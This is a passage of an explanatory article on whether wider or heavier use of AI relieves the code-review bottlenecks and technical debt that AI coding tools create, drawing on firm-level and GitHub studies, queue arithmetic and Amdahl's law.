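# Does using more AI in software engineering fix the problems that AI coding tools create?

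## The claim, and how code becomes working software

AI coding tools use large language models to write, change and explain software. Some are coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a person writes the program. GitHub Copilot began this way in 2022. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are coding agents, which carry out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running tests themselves. Companies buy these tools because software is slow and expensive to make, and teams that adopt them usually write more code. But many of these teams then find that proposed changes pile up faster than people can read them, the code becomes harder to follow, and maintaining it takes more work. One popular answer is that such teams need more AI. Whether that can work depends on how people spend their time when they make software, so it helps to follow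 a single change from beginning to end.

### One change, from request to upkeep

For example, customers of an online shop might want to store a second delivery address. Someone at the company writes the request down as an issue, an entry in the project's list of tasks. The team decides how many addresses a customer may keep, which one the checkout page offers first, and what happens to an order when the customer deletes its address. To work on the issue, a developer starts a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change everyone else's version of the code. The developer saves the work in commits, each of which contains a few related edits and a short description, and the team can reverse a commit later.

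The new code then has to pass tests, which are small programs that run it and check the result, for instance that a parcel goes to the second address. In most teams, a server runs all the tests on every change, which developers call continuous integration. The server may also run a program that inspects the code without executing it and flags possible defects or bad practices. Each flag is called a static-analysis warning.

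When the work looks ready, the developer opens a pull request, a set of code changes that needs approval before it joins the shared code. (Meta calls it a diff.) In code review, someone other than the author reads the changes and approves them or sends them back. Review catches mistakes, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also spreads knowledge of the code, brings newcomers in and gives the company a point of control. If the reviewer sends the request back, the author revises it and somebody has to read it again. After approval, the team merges the change into the shared code. Later, it packages the merged changes into a release, the version that customers use.

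Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model this chain as a hierarchy in which each layer's output needs further effort before it contributes to the next. Lines of code that nobody submits, or pull requests that nobody merges, don't help the shop's customers.

Code still takes work after release. Six months later, the shop wants to sell gift cards, and a different developer has to work out how the address code behaves. If the original author copied the address form into four pages instead of writing it once, every later correction has to be made four times. Shortcomings in code that make later changes slower or riskier are called technical debt. Code complexity, a score computed from a program's branches, loops and nesting, roughly indicates how hard the code will be to follow. Engineers also track the whole team's throughput (how much change it delivers,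 and how fast) and instability (how often those changes fail or need rework).

### Where the strain appears

AI tools first sped up the writing of code, and most complaints are about the steps that follow. Agarwal and colleagues collected engineering blogs and Reddit threads about code review and analysed a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. These accounts tend to start from the premise that a company can review more code only by finding more reviewers, while AI multiplies the code each developer can produce. Overloaded reviewers skim, or they spend more of their week reviewing and grow tired of it.

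Practitioners also describe AI-written code as harder to review, line for line. It looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful. And since no person decided why the code should be the way it is, the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasons. If the review is shallow, nobody on the team ends up knowing the code well, and the next repair takes longer. Agarwal and colleagues built this theory from practitioners' arguments and present it for others to test, though company data do show review times rising. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, dates the change to January 2026, when directors began telling him that the bottleneck was moving from coding to review. A boom in AI review tools followed.

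### Three ways to use more AI

"More AI" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

Heavier use means doing more of the coding with AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by adopting AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened month by month. The best argument for continuing despite early problems comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Its *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a "J-Curve", in which productivity dips and delivery becomes unstable before the gains arrive. If that is right, waiting times and rework should come back down in the same teams as their use of AI keeps rising. The J-curve is wrong if queues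 and failures keep growing with use long after people have learned the tools. Without a deadline, however, almost any bad result can be explained as the early dip. DORA also warns that generating more code without proper oversight can add checking work and long-term technical debt.

Others hope that more capable AI will solve the problem. Charlie Graham, in *Stop worrying about technical debt*, writes that debt now "just lasts until the next model comes out". When a new frontier model appears, Graham has it search the company's code for security, performance and quality problems that older models overlooked. Evidence for this view would be that later models' changes need fewer corrections and that old debt shrinks after such a clean-up. It would count against the view if each change got better but the number of changes grew faster. A company may also need to change its product before a better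 model arrives. *Does code quality still matter* (2026) describes earlier experience in which organisations that neglected quality accumulated so much debt that they could no longer respond to business demands in time.

Wider use of AI means applying it to review, testing and repair as well as to coding. In AI review, a model comments on, summarises or approves a pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. The company responded with a team of agents that reads nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and people still gave the approval. More code now gets a proper reading, but more comments could mean more work for everyone. To show that wider use relieves the strain, a team would need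 to find that people spend less time per change, the queue gets shorter, and no more defects reach users than before.

Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues at Microsoft and GitHub go further in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026). They want AI at every stage, from choosing what to improve to handling failures in production, yet they call reviewing "a mostly open challenge". Their agents imitate expert reviewers, using guidance drawn from past reviews, and comment before a person reviews the code. The researchers say the evidence that this shortens reviews is so far anecdotal.

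### Two views of the bottleneck

Addy Osmani, a software engineer who maintains popular open-source projects, makes a practical case for wider use of AI in *Agentic Code Review* (2026). He argues that code review used to keep up only because writing code was slow. Experienced engineers could review a change faster than their junior colleagues could write it. An agent can write a thousand lines faster than a person can read a paragraph, so the constraint is now a person's confidence that the change is right. But Osmani finds that the tools producing the extra code are also his best way to keep up with it. He gives Claude Code or Codex a batch of incoming pull requests and asks which look safe to merge, which need more work and which are dangerous. He doesn't merge anything based on the tool's assessment alone. He spends a few minutes confirming the pull requests it considers safe and reads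 the risky ones carefully.

Osmani acknowledges that this approach has limits. If one model writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, all three may share the same blind spots and give the same wrong answer with high confidence. A reviewing model also can't determine whether the change was worth making, and it rarely detects a requirement that nobody wrote down. He would therefore have people read more of the code when an error could do more damage. Leaving nearly all the reading to AI is defensible for someone working alone on a project without users, but not for a team that runs a payments system.

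Osmani recommends using two AI reviewers of different makes for important code. He bases this on a trial in which an engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 distinct places in the code, 93.4% of which were flagged by only one of the four. Osmani reads this as a sign that the tools complement each other, but the overlap would look much the same if many of the flags were noise. The evidence from his own triage is also limited, because it is one maintainer's experience without a measured before and after. It does show that AI can save a reviewer's attention without taking over the decision, which sceptics tend to overlook.

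The opposing view is that coding was never the constraint. InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven’t Sped up Delivery* (2026) reports an argument by Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel company Agoda, that AI had measurably raised individual developers' output but projects sped up surprisingly little. The slow parts were specification and verification, which both need human judgment. Stern sees this as a rediscovery of "No Silver Bullet", the 1986 essay in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that the hard part of software is working out exactly what to build, rather than writing the code. Two product builders writing for the publisher O'Reilly in 2026 say that releases in their industry were held up by product decisions, design reviews, quality checks, compliance and infrastructure. AI made it easier to start work, so more half-finished work now waits on these same steps.

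This is a strong objection to heavier use of AI but a weaker one to wider use, because it doesn't prove that AI can't help with specifying and verifying too. Google Cloud goes further, arguing that better prompts and faster models will not fix the constraint and that teams have to change how they work together and review code. Osmani would accept much of that. The remaining dispute is over how much of the checking needs a person, which has to be measured.

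### The arithmetic of a faster step

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, puts a number on the objection. Let p be the share of the total time that one step takes, and s the factor by which that step speeds up. The rest of the work still takes 1 − p of the old time, and the faster step takes p/s, so the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes twice as fast, total time falls by 15%, to 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of what it was. Even if coding took no time, 70% of the original total would remain. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, gives a more extreme example, in which a step that takes 20% of the time becomes twenty times faster. The whole job then goes only 1.235 times as fast, and it could never go more than 1.25 times as fast, however much faster that step became. Pavlenko and colleagues report the same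 effect from inside Microsoft, where even tenfold gains in coding lead to only modest gains across the whole process.

Whether 30% is realistic depends on what counts as coding. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), a field study at the software company SAP, 21 developers estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who put coding at about 11% of their week and code review at about 5%. That survey split the week into sixteen activities and counted refactoring, debugging and writing tests separately from coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a figure above 60% for a broader definition that includes such related work. Doubling the speed of coding would save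 about 5.5% of developers' time under the narrow definition and about 30% under the broad one. The broad definition is probably fairer for agents that test and debug their own code.

The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another, and it counts only hours of work. A pull request can wait four days for a reviewer while almost no work is done on it, and if the reviewer is free only on Friday, writing the code faster doesn't bring the release any closer. The time spent on other steps also changes when developers use AI. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of that time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) analyses screen recordings from 74 of the tasks and reports that, with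 AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking the AI's output. If a project takes 100 hours, including 30 for coding and 10 for review, halving the coding time saves 15 hours, but an increase in review time from 10 hours to 25 would cancel that saving.

A queue makes matters worse, because unfinished work carries over from week to week. Imagine a team whose reviewers can do 24 reviews a week. Developers submit 20 pull requests a week, and reviewers send 13% of them back for a second review. That makes 22.6 reviews, so the reviewers keep up. Then the team adopts AI tools. Developers submit 23% more pull requests, or 24.6, and reviewers send back 25% of them, which makes 30.75 reviews. The backlog grows by 6.75 reviews every week. After ten weeks, the reviewers would need nearly three weeks to clear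 it, even if nobody submitted anything new.

Heavier use of AI adds requests and makes this team's backlog grow faster, unless it also improves the code. A newer model might write code so good that reviewers never send anything back, but 24.6 requests would still need 24.6 passes, which is slightly over capacity. Better code can't clear the backlog unless each request also takes less time to read. AI review that removes a third of the work lowers the load to 20.5 passes, and the backlog starts to shrink. The developers see the queue moving and submit 25% more requests, which raises the load to 25.6 passes, and the reviewers fall behind again.

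One remedy that uses no AI is to accept fewer pull requests for review. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes an open-source project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from anyone not already trusted. The imaginary team would handle fewer requests this way than before it had the tools if reviewers sent back a quarter of what they saw, because 24 passes a week would then cover only 19.2 requests.

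### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Real teams don't have a known capacity or a fixed rate of return, and they change in many ways at once. Suppose developers who adopt an AI tool go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 15, while similar developers who don't adopt it go from 8 to 10. Comparing the adopters with their own past gives a difference of 5, and so does comparing the two groups afterwards. But the non-adopters improved by 2 without the tool, perhaps because a big project began that spring, and the adopters would presumably have improved by 2 without it as well. Difference-in-differences therefore subtracts the non-adopters' gain from the adopters' gain: (15 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 3.

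The method depends on the assumption that, without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups don't need to start at the same level, and they rarely do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters opened far more pull requests than their coworkers even before adopting. When people adopt at different times, researchers can align them by the month each started and compare them with people who haven't yet adopted. An order that reaches everyone on the same day leaves no such comparison group, so He and colleagues estimate the effect of adopting AI, not the effect of the order.

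Without this care, the numbers can differ widely. GitClear, a company that analyses code, found that daily AI users produced about four times the raw output of non-users, but only around 12% more than they had produced a year earlier. Osmani combines the two figures to mean four times the code for a tenth more value. But the figures have different baselines, and much of the fourfold gap may exist because developers who were already prolific took up AI.

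Even a sound comparison is no use if it measures the wrong quantity, and the most common wrong quantity is the amount of code. Longer or more complex contributions aren't necessarily more valuable, as the research group Epoch AI notes in its analysis of OpenAI's programmers. Once a company makes merged pull requests a target, people also have a reason to produce more of them. The definition of a review can also reverse a result. In public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests had no reader except the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

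Surveys have a different weakness, which is that developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, the developers whom AI slowed down believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR has since tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but METR (2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too small. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in May 2026, respondents estimated the gain in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's researchers, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

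The companies that sell the tools hold much of the best data. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found roughly 1.7 times as many issues in those co-written with AI as in those people wrote alone. The finding may be correct, but it also helps CodeRabbit sell its product. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, supplied Harvard economists with data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and announced that code quality did not seem to be suffering. The two firms looked at different code and sell different products, and a buyer who read only one of them would form a view of whether there was anything to fix that depended on which one it was.

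## More code but little more software: 700 firms and 100,000 developers

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, the Harvard economists who worked with Jellyfish's data, have revised their study at least twice since that announcement, and the results have changed. Unlike most researchers, they can follow the same work from the first lines of code to the finished task.

The August 2026 version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data come from Jellyfish, whose product connects to the systems that a software company already runs. The product collects personnel records, code changes from GitHub, tasks from issue trackers such as Jira, meetings from staff calendars, and data on the use of Copilot, Cursor (a code editor with built-in AI) and Claude Code. The dataset contains some 300 million recorded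 events.

Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use difference-in-differences, with later adopters and non-adopters as the comparison group. This method assumes that all these firms would have changed alike without AI. Chen and Stratton defend that assumption by describing how companies buy software. A firm has to gather information, get approval from its security staff and lawyers, and run a small trial. How long this takes varies a great deal, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This defence is reasonable for firms that adopted a few months apart, but weaker for firms that never adopted, because they may differ in more than how long they take to approve software.

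### From "no more software" to a little more

Coding assistants made little difference. Lines of code rose 12%, commits 9% and pull requests 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Coding agents had larger effects, raising lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These figures are averages over everyone at a firm that adopted the tool, including people who never opened it. For example, if half the engineers use an agent and write 60% more code, the firm's average rises by 30%.

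Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which a firm closes once the code is running in its live product. They also counted resolved epics, Jira's name for whole projects or features. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The data ruled out an output gain of more than 12%.

Slashdot's headline, *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), went further than the result. Chen and Stratton couldn't exclude a 10% gain in finished work, which most companies would welcome. The firms also didn't clearly use AI to do the same work with fewer people. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers alone they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

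A newer version, dated 14 November 2026, has data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that version's results for 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After a firm adopted agents, lines of code rose 44% and pull requests 35.7%. Resolved issues rose 13.7%, a result Chen and Stratton call borderline.

The economists' best estimate is now that agents increase output by 13.7%, which is above the 12% ceiling they gave in August and no longer matches the claim that agents add no output. But the new estimate is uncertain. If "borderline" means that the range of plausible values just touches zero, the range also reaches up to about 27%. In both versions, finished work grew less than code. In August, finished issues grew at most 40% as much as lines of code did (12 divided by 30). In November, the best estimate is 31% (13.7 divided by 44).

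The larger gains might come from better tools, more practice with them, or a change in the sample, which shrank by a net 63 firms between the two versions. A different set of firms can produce a different average even if the tools haven't changed.

### Worse drafts, or only more of them

Review slowed in both versions. In November, the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5% longer. Reviewers and authors exchanged 38.6% more comments on each change.

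Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, reports that reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request while the pull requests stayed the same size. More code could explain a longer queue, but not why each pull request needed more correction. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can therefore change both how much code developers draft and how good the drafts are.

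A hypothetical team shows why the second matters so much. The team has 1,050 working hours a week. A change takes 8 hours to draft and 2 hours to review, and reviewers reject one draft in five. The average change therefore needs 1.25 reviews (1 divided by 0.8), or 2.5 hours of reviewing. If we ignore the time spent fixing rejected drafts, the team finishes 100 changes a week and spends 250 hours on review. With a coding agent, drafting takes only 5 hours, but reviewers reject two drafts in five, so each change needs 1.67 reviews, or 3.33 hours. If the team still spends 250 hours a week on review, it finishes only 75 changes. If it moves 170 hours from coding to review, it finishes 126.

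A newer agent whose drafts failed only as often as the old ones would raise that to 140. If the drafts stay bad but an AI reviewer halves the time each review takes, the team finishes about 157. In this example, wider use of AI helps the team finish more than the newer agent does, but different numbers could reverse that result. If the reviewer saved time by missing defects, the time saved would not be worth it.

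Firms do seem to have moved people from coding to review. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that labour spent on coding fell 22.7% and labour spent on review rose 43.4%. Firms can only move so many people this way, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. A new hire or an engineer from another team can't take over that work in the first week.

Review labour rose an estimated 43.4% while pull requests rose 35.7%, so labour per pull request rose only about 6%. This doesn't quite support Woodruff's conclusion that firms respond to AI by reading code more closely. If the two figures are comparable, most of the extra delay comes from waiting and from sending changes back and forth. An AI reviewer that catches simple mistakes before a person looks could prevent some of those exchanges, even if the person reads no faster.

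The slower reviews could have causes other than bad drafts. Pipeline Mag mentions stricter approval rules that companies introduced after outages. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at such a company, where a senior colleague now has to approve any AI-generated code. Under a rule like that, a perfect draft waits as long as a bad one, so a better model wouldn't shorten the queue. AI review tools may also have added some of the comments, though people wrote most of them.

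Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the problems. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the drafts had been no worse to begin with. Woodruff also notes that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages, on which the study has no data, and that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

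By November, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but review still became slower after the firms adopted coding agents. Adopting review tools is therefore not enough to keep review from slowing down, at least while people still do most of the reviewing. This doesn't show that AI review fails, since the wait might have been longer without it.

### The projection to 2031

Chen and Stratton also use their model to project software output five years ahead. If review keeps its present pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its present level. Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to the larger figure. They could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or they could let one model approve another's work and set a target for time to merge. Either approach would shorten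 the approval time shown on a company's dashboard.

Neither scenario is a forecast. In the first, nobody gets any quicker at reviewing for five years, which is hard to believe when most of the firms already have tools meant to help. The second requires growth of about 35% a year, and every other step would have to keep up. Once review stopped holding things up, a company might well be unable to decide quickly enough what to build, or to find customers for it. If the model is roughly right about the present, the gap between the two scenarios gives an idea of how much could depend on review.

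The model's treatment of quality also matters. In another setting, METR (2026) used the growth in lines of code to estimate how much coding agents speed up researchers at Anthropic. If coding took half of the researchers' time before AI and they now produce eight times as much code, a standard production function gives 8 to the power of 0.5, or 2.83 times the output. But METR has to assume that each line is as good as one written before 2025, and no wordier.

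With the 44% from Chen and Stratton's firms, the same formula gives a 20% rise in output where coding is half of the work and a 12% rise where it is 30%. The measured 13.7% is between the two, so the output figures alone don't prove that drafts got worse. That part of the model depends on the review records, and stricter rules could have produced some of the same pattern there.

### Three generations of tools

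Demirer and colleagues studied individual developers instead of firms. Their National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares three generations of AI tools. The oldest is autocomplete, such as Copilot in 2022. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex on a remote server, take a whole task and submit a pull request.

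The researchers identified adopters from Microsoft's records of Copilot use and from traces in public code, such as the settings file that Claude Code reads when it starts. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool, and compared the adopter's results with that developer's results from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier results because many developers in the same year may have used AI without leaving a trace.

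The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. The estimates for autonomous agents count only the agents' own work, as a percentage of what the developer used to produce.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
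| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

Adding along the rows gives the figures that most reports of the study repeat. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raises commits by about 40%, autocomplete and interactive agents together by 140%, and all three tools by 180%. The effect of all three is smaller for projects (50%) and releases (30%).

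These totals combine estimates from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers saw the full 180%. The 30% for releases includes nothing from autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. It also comes from a minority of the sample, because the method can only use developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool.

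### Why a flood of code adds so few releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a weak-link model of their production hierarchy, in which each layer combines the output of the layer below with further work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far a surplus of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is high, plenty of code can compensate for a lack of review. If σ is zero, extra code is useless without more review, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

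Suppose the output of one layer grows by a factor A while people do the same amount of work at the next layer. The next layer's output then grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the material from below. If the lower layer supplies 1% more, the next layer produces about θ% more.

The researchers fitted the formula to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines, and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete raised the number of lines by 228%, so A = 3.28. Applying the formula once gives about 54% more files, close to the 51% in the data. Applying it five times, once for each step from lines to releases, gives about 9% more releases, compared with 10% in the data.

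Under the same formula, releases would rise by only about 9.5% even if the supply of lines of code grew without limit. In this model, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all of that gain, so heavier use of a tool that only writes lines would add very little.

Interactive agents exceeded that limit, with 20% more releases. This fits the model if the agents also help at later steps, such as assembling files and preparing pull requests. When the researchers applied the values from autocomplete to interactive agents, the predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too low. A small improvement near the end of the process can increase output more than a large one at the start, because fewer steps remain to reduce its effect. This is the best theoretical argument for using AI for review.

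The value of 0.25 shouldn't carry much weight by itself. Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five results, assumed both were the same at every layer, and call their production function "highly stylized". Their formula also holds human effort fixed, but Chen and Stratton's estimates suggest that firms shift people from coding to review. Releases are also a crude unit, because a team that publishes monthly will have twelve releases a year however much it puts into each one. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from fuller releases rather than from a bottleneck.

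### What newer tools changed

Some of the evidence is encouraging for people waiting for a better model. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during 2022, had no such late rise. The researchers conclude that the growing effect came more from better models than from developers' practice with the tool. This counts against the J-curve to the extent that the J-curve depends on people learning.

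But with autocomplete, releases rose only 28% as much as commits, and with interactive agents, only 19% as much. The agents produced more finished software than autocomplete did, but also more code that hadn't led to a release.

The gain in releases also came almost entirely from users of one tool. Releases rose 29% among adopters of Claude Code, but only 1% among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent and 0.2% among adopters of Codex, and neither of the last two figures is distinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code is the better tool or its users are better programmers. They note that people who choose a command-line tool may be more sophisticated coders who would get more out of any AI. All the adopters in the sample had started by December 2025, so the estimates don't show how much the models of 2026 have narrowed the gap.

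The researchers expect the gap to narrow as AI takes over later steps. In an interview with MIT Sloan, the business school where he works, Demirer recommended finding where people spend too much of their time and seeing how AI could help, as long as the work doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. If four in five code reviews come from people who already know the code, then code review depends on both.

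Released software may still go unused. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser also increased. Yet total use of new apps and extensions in their first three months didn't rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have no attention to spare for them. The stores also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where faster coding may be most valuable.

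### Objections to the numbers

Counting finished issues can mislead if their size changes. With AI, a developer might take on an issue that would once have been split into three, and the count would then understate the gain. Chen and Stratton checked for this in August by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average prediction didn't change after firms adopted AI. An older paper, *Impact of AI-Tooling on the Engineering Workspace* (Chretien and Albarran, 2024), reported that tasks at four companies using Copilot had become 16% smaller on average. A fall of that size would more than cancel a 13.7% rise in the number of issues. Data from four companies using 2024 tools is weak evidence for correcting 2026 results, but it makes it harder to assume that any error in the count understates AI's benefit.

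Task counts also don't measure how well the work was done. When Jellyfish presented the preliminary results, it suggested that engineers may use the time they save for extra testing, more thorough reviews or reducing technical debt. If so, there should later be fewer bugs and the code should be easier to change. Bug reports were unchanged in the November version, so they show no sign of this benefit yet, but it could take years to appear.

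Adoption also isn't random, so simple comparisons between companies can greatly overstate AI's effect. In Jellyfish's own benchmark, quoted in Briefly's *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output*, companies with the heaviest AI use merged 2.2 pull requests per engineer a week, 96% more than the 1.12 at companies with little use. Chen and Stratton, who also used Jellyfish's data but compared firms' changes over time, found increases in pull requests of 23% and later 35.7%. The measures differ somewhat, but much of the rest of the gap is probably due to the kind of company that adopts AI early.

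Difference-in-differences doesn't remove every bias of this sort. A firm might buy coding agents just as it starts a big project, which would overstate AI's effect, or because its projects are late, which would understate it. Demirer and colleagues similarly worried that developers might try a new tool during a busy spell, so they ran their method on two products without AI. For GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, the early jump in commits faded to no lasting effect. For Docker, a program for packaging software, the increase settled at 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents. Even if the whole 23% came from bias, most of the effect of AI on commits would remain.

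The gap between code and finished work is more reliable than either number alone. A busy spell should raise both lines of code and resolved issues, so it can't easily explain why lines of code grew three times as much. The two studies also found the gap in different places, one in companies' internal systems and the other in public projects.

A University of Chicago study of Cursor's agent across 1,000 organisations found that the agent can greatly increase software output without harming fix rates, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. This need not contradict Chen and Stratton. Reviewers may be returning more drafts to keep merged code as good as before, in which case a study of merged code would find no decline.

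The benefits may just be delayed. Jellyfish raised this possibility at the start of 2026, and Demirer and colleagues found that releases climbed gradually after adoption, while commits jumped at once. Their measurements stop at 30 weeks, so a product that takes a year to build wouldn't appear in them. The November figures from Chen and Stratton, with five more months of data and a larger gain in resolved issues, are consistent with output lagging behind code, but also with the agents having improved. To tell these explanations apart, the economists would have to follow the earliest adopters month by month and check whether their finished work kept growing in periods when the tools stayed the same.

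## Open-source projects that adopted Cursor or coding agents

Open-source projects keep their entire history in public, so researchers can follow the earliest adopters of an AI tool month by month and inspect their code. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) did this for 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, in *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper for a conference in April 2026, has slightly different numbers.

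### A surge that lasted two months

Developers can use Cursor without leaving any trace in a project. But many teams save a file of standing instructions for it, often called .cursorrules, with their code, and the project's history shows when they added it. The researchers searched GitHub for such files and found them in 3,306 projects. To exclude homework and spam, they kept only projects that at least ten users had starred (GitHub's form of bookmarking). The remaining projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors.

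A saved file proves only that someone tried Cursor. The other contributors may never have used it, and the person who wrote the file may have stopped using it a week later. The estimates therefore average over enthusiastic users and people who had stopped using Cursor.

The researchers matched each adopter with up to three projects that used the same programming language and had seemed equally likely to adopt, judging by their age and activity in earlier months. This gave them 1,380 controls. They then used difference-in-differences on monthly data up to August 2025.

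In the first month, adopters are estimated to have added 281% more lines of code and made 55% more commits than they would have without Cursor. In the second month, the gains were 48% and 14.5%. After that, there was no significant gain. This pattern is the reverse of DORA's J-curve, in which performance dips before it improves.

The researchers also measured code quality by running SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, on each project every month. Warnings rose by an average of 30% and code complexity by 42%, and neither increase faded as the surge had. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

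Heavier use didn't help. In projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, the surge still faded, and warnings and complexity rose more than average.

These were early tools. Cursor's agent mode arrived in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025, so the first adopters started with a less autonomous tool. The data end three months before the release of Opus 4.5, after which Demirer et al. saw Claude Code's effect on commits jump. Projects that adopted Cursor later seem to have had slightly smaller increases in warnings and complexity. He et al. can't tell whether this was because the models had improved or because different kinds of projects were adopting Cursor by then.

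The results for quality also depend on the statistical method. He and colleagues tried an alternative that estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the estimates. It gave a 10% fall in warnings and a 4% fall in complexity, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that the monthly groups were too small for this method to detect a real effect. But low precision alone doesn't explain the gap between the methods, because the alternative's standard errors imply that warnings rose by at most about 14% and complexity by at most 20%, while the main method's ranges start at 18% and 27%. Another difference is that the main method adjusts for things that changed after adoption, such as code size, while the alternative adjusts only for the project's characteristics before adoption. The researchers advise caution about the quality results for this reason.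 The early surge in output appeared with every method.

### How much complexity slows a project down

The surge may have ended because the new code slowed later work. If complex code is slower to change, a project that becomes more complex one month should produce less the next. He et al. tested this with a second model relating a project's complexity in one month to the lines it adds in the next. They used values from two and three months earlier to isolate the part of the change in complexity that recent events can't have caused, which reduces the risk of mistaking cause for effect.

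Both quantities are in logarithms, and the estimated coefficient is −0.718. If complexity grows from C₀ to C₁, the next month's added lines are therefore multiplied by

(C₁/C₀)^(−0.718).

For a 42% rise in complexity, this is 1.42^(−0.718) ≈ 0.78, or about 22% fewer lines. The corresponding coefficient for warnings is −0.588, so a 30% rise in warnings would mean about 14% fewer lines. (The two losses come from separate models and probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.)

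The 22% loss is much smaller than Cursor's own effect. In the complexity model, Cursor's coefficient is 1.044, so adopters add e^1.044 ≈ 2.84 times as many lines, all else equal. After the loss, they would still add 2.84 × 0.78 ≈ 2.2 times as many as before.

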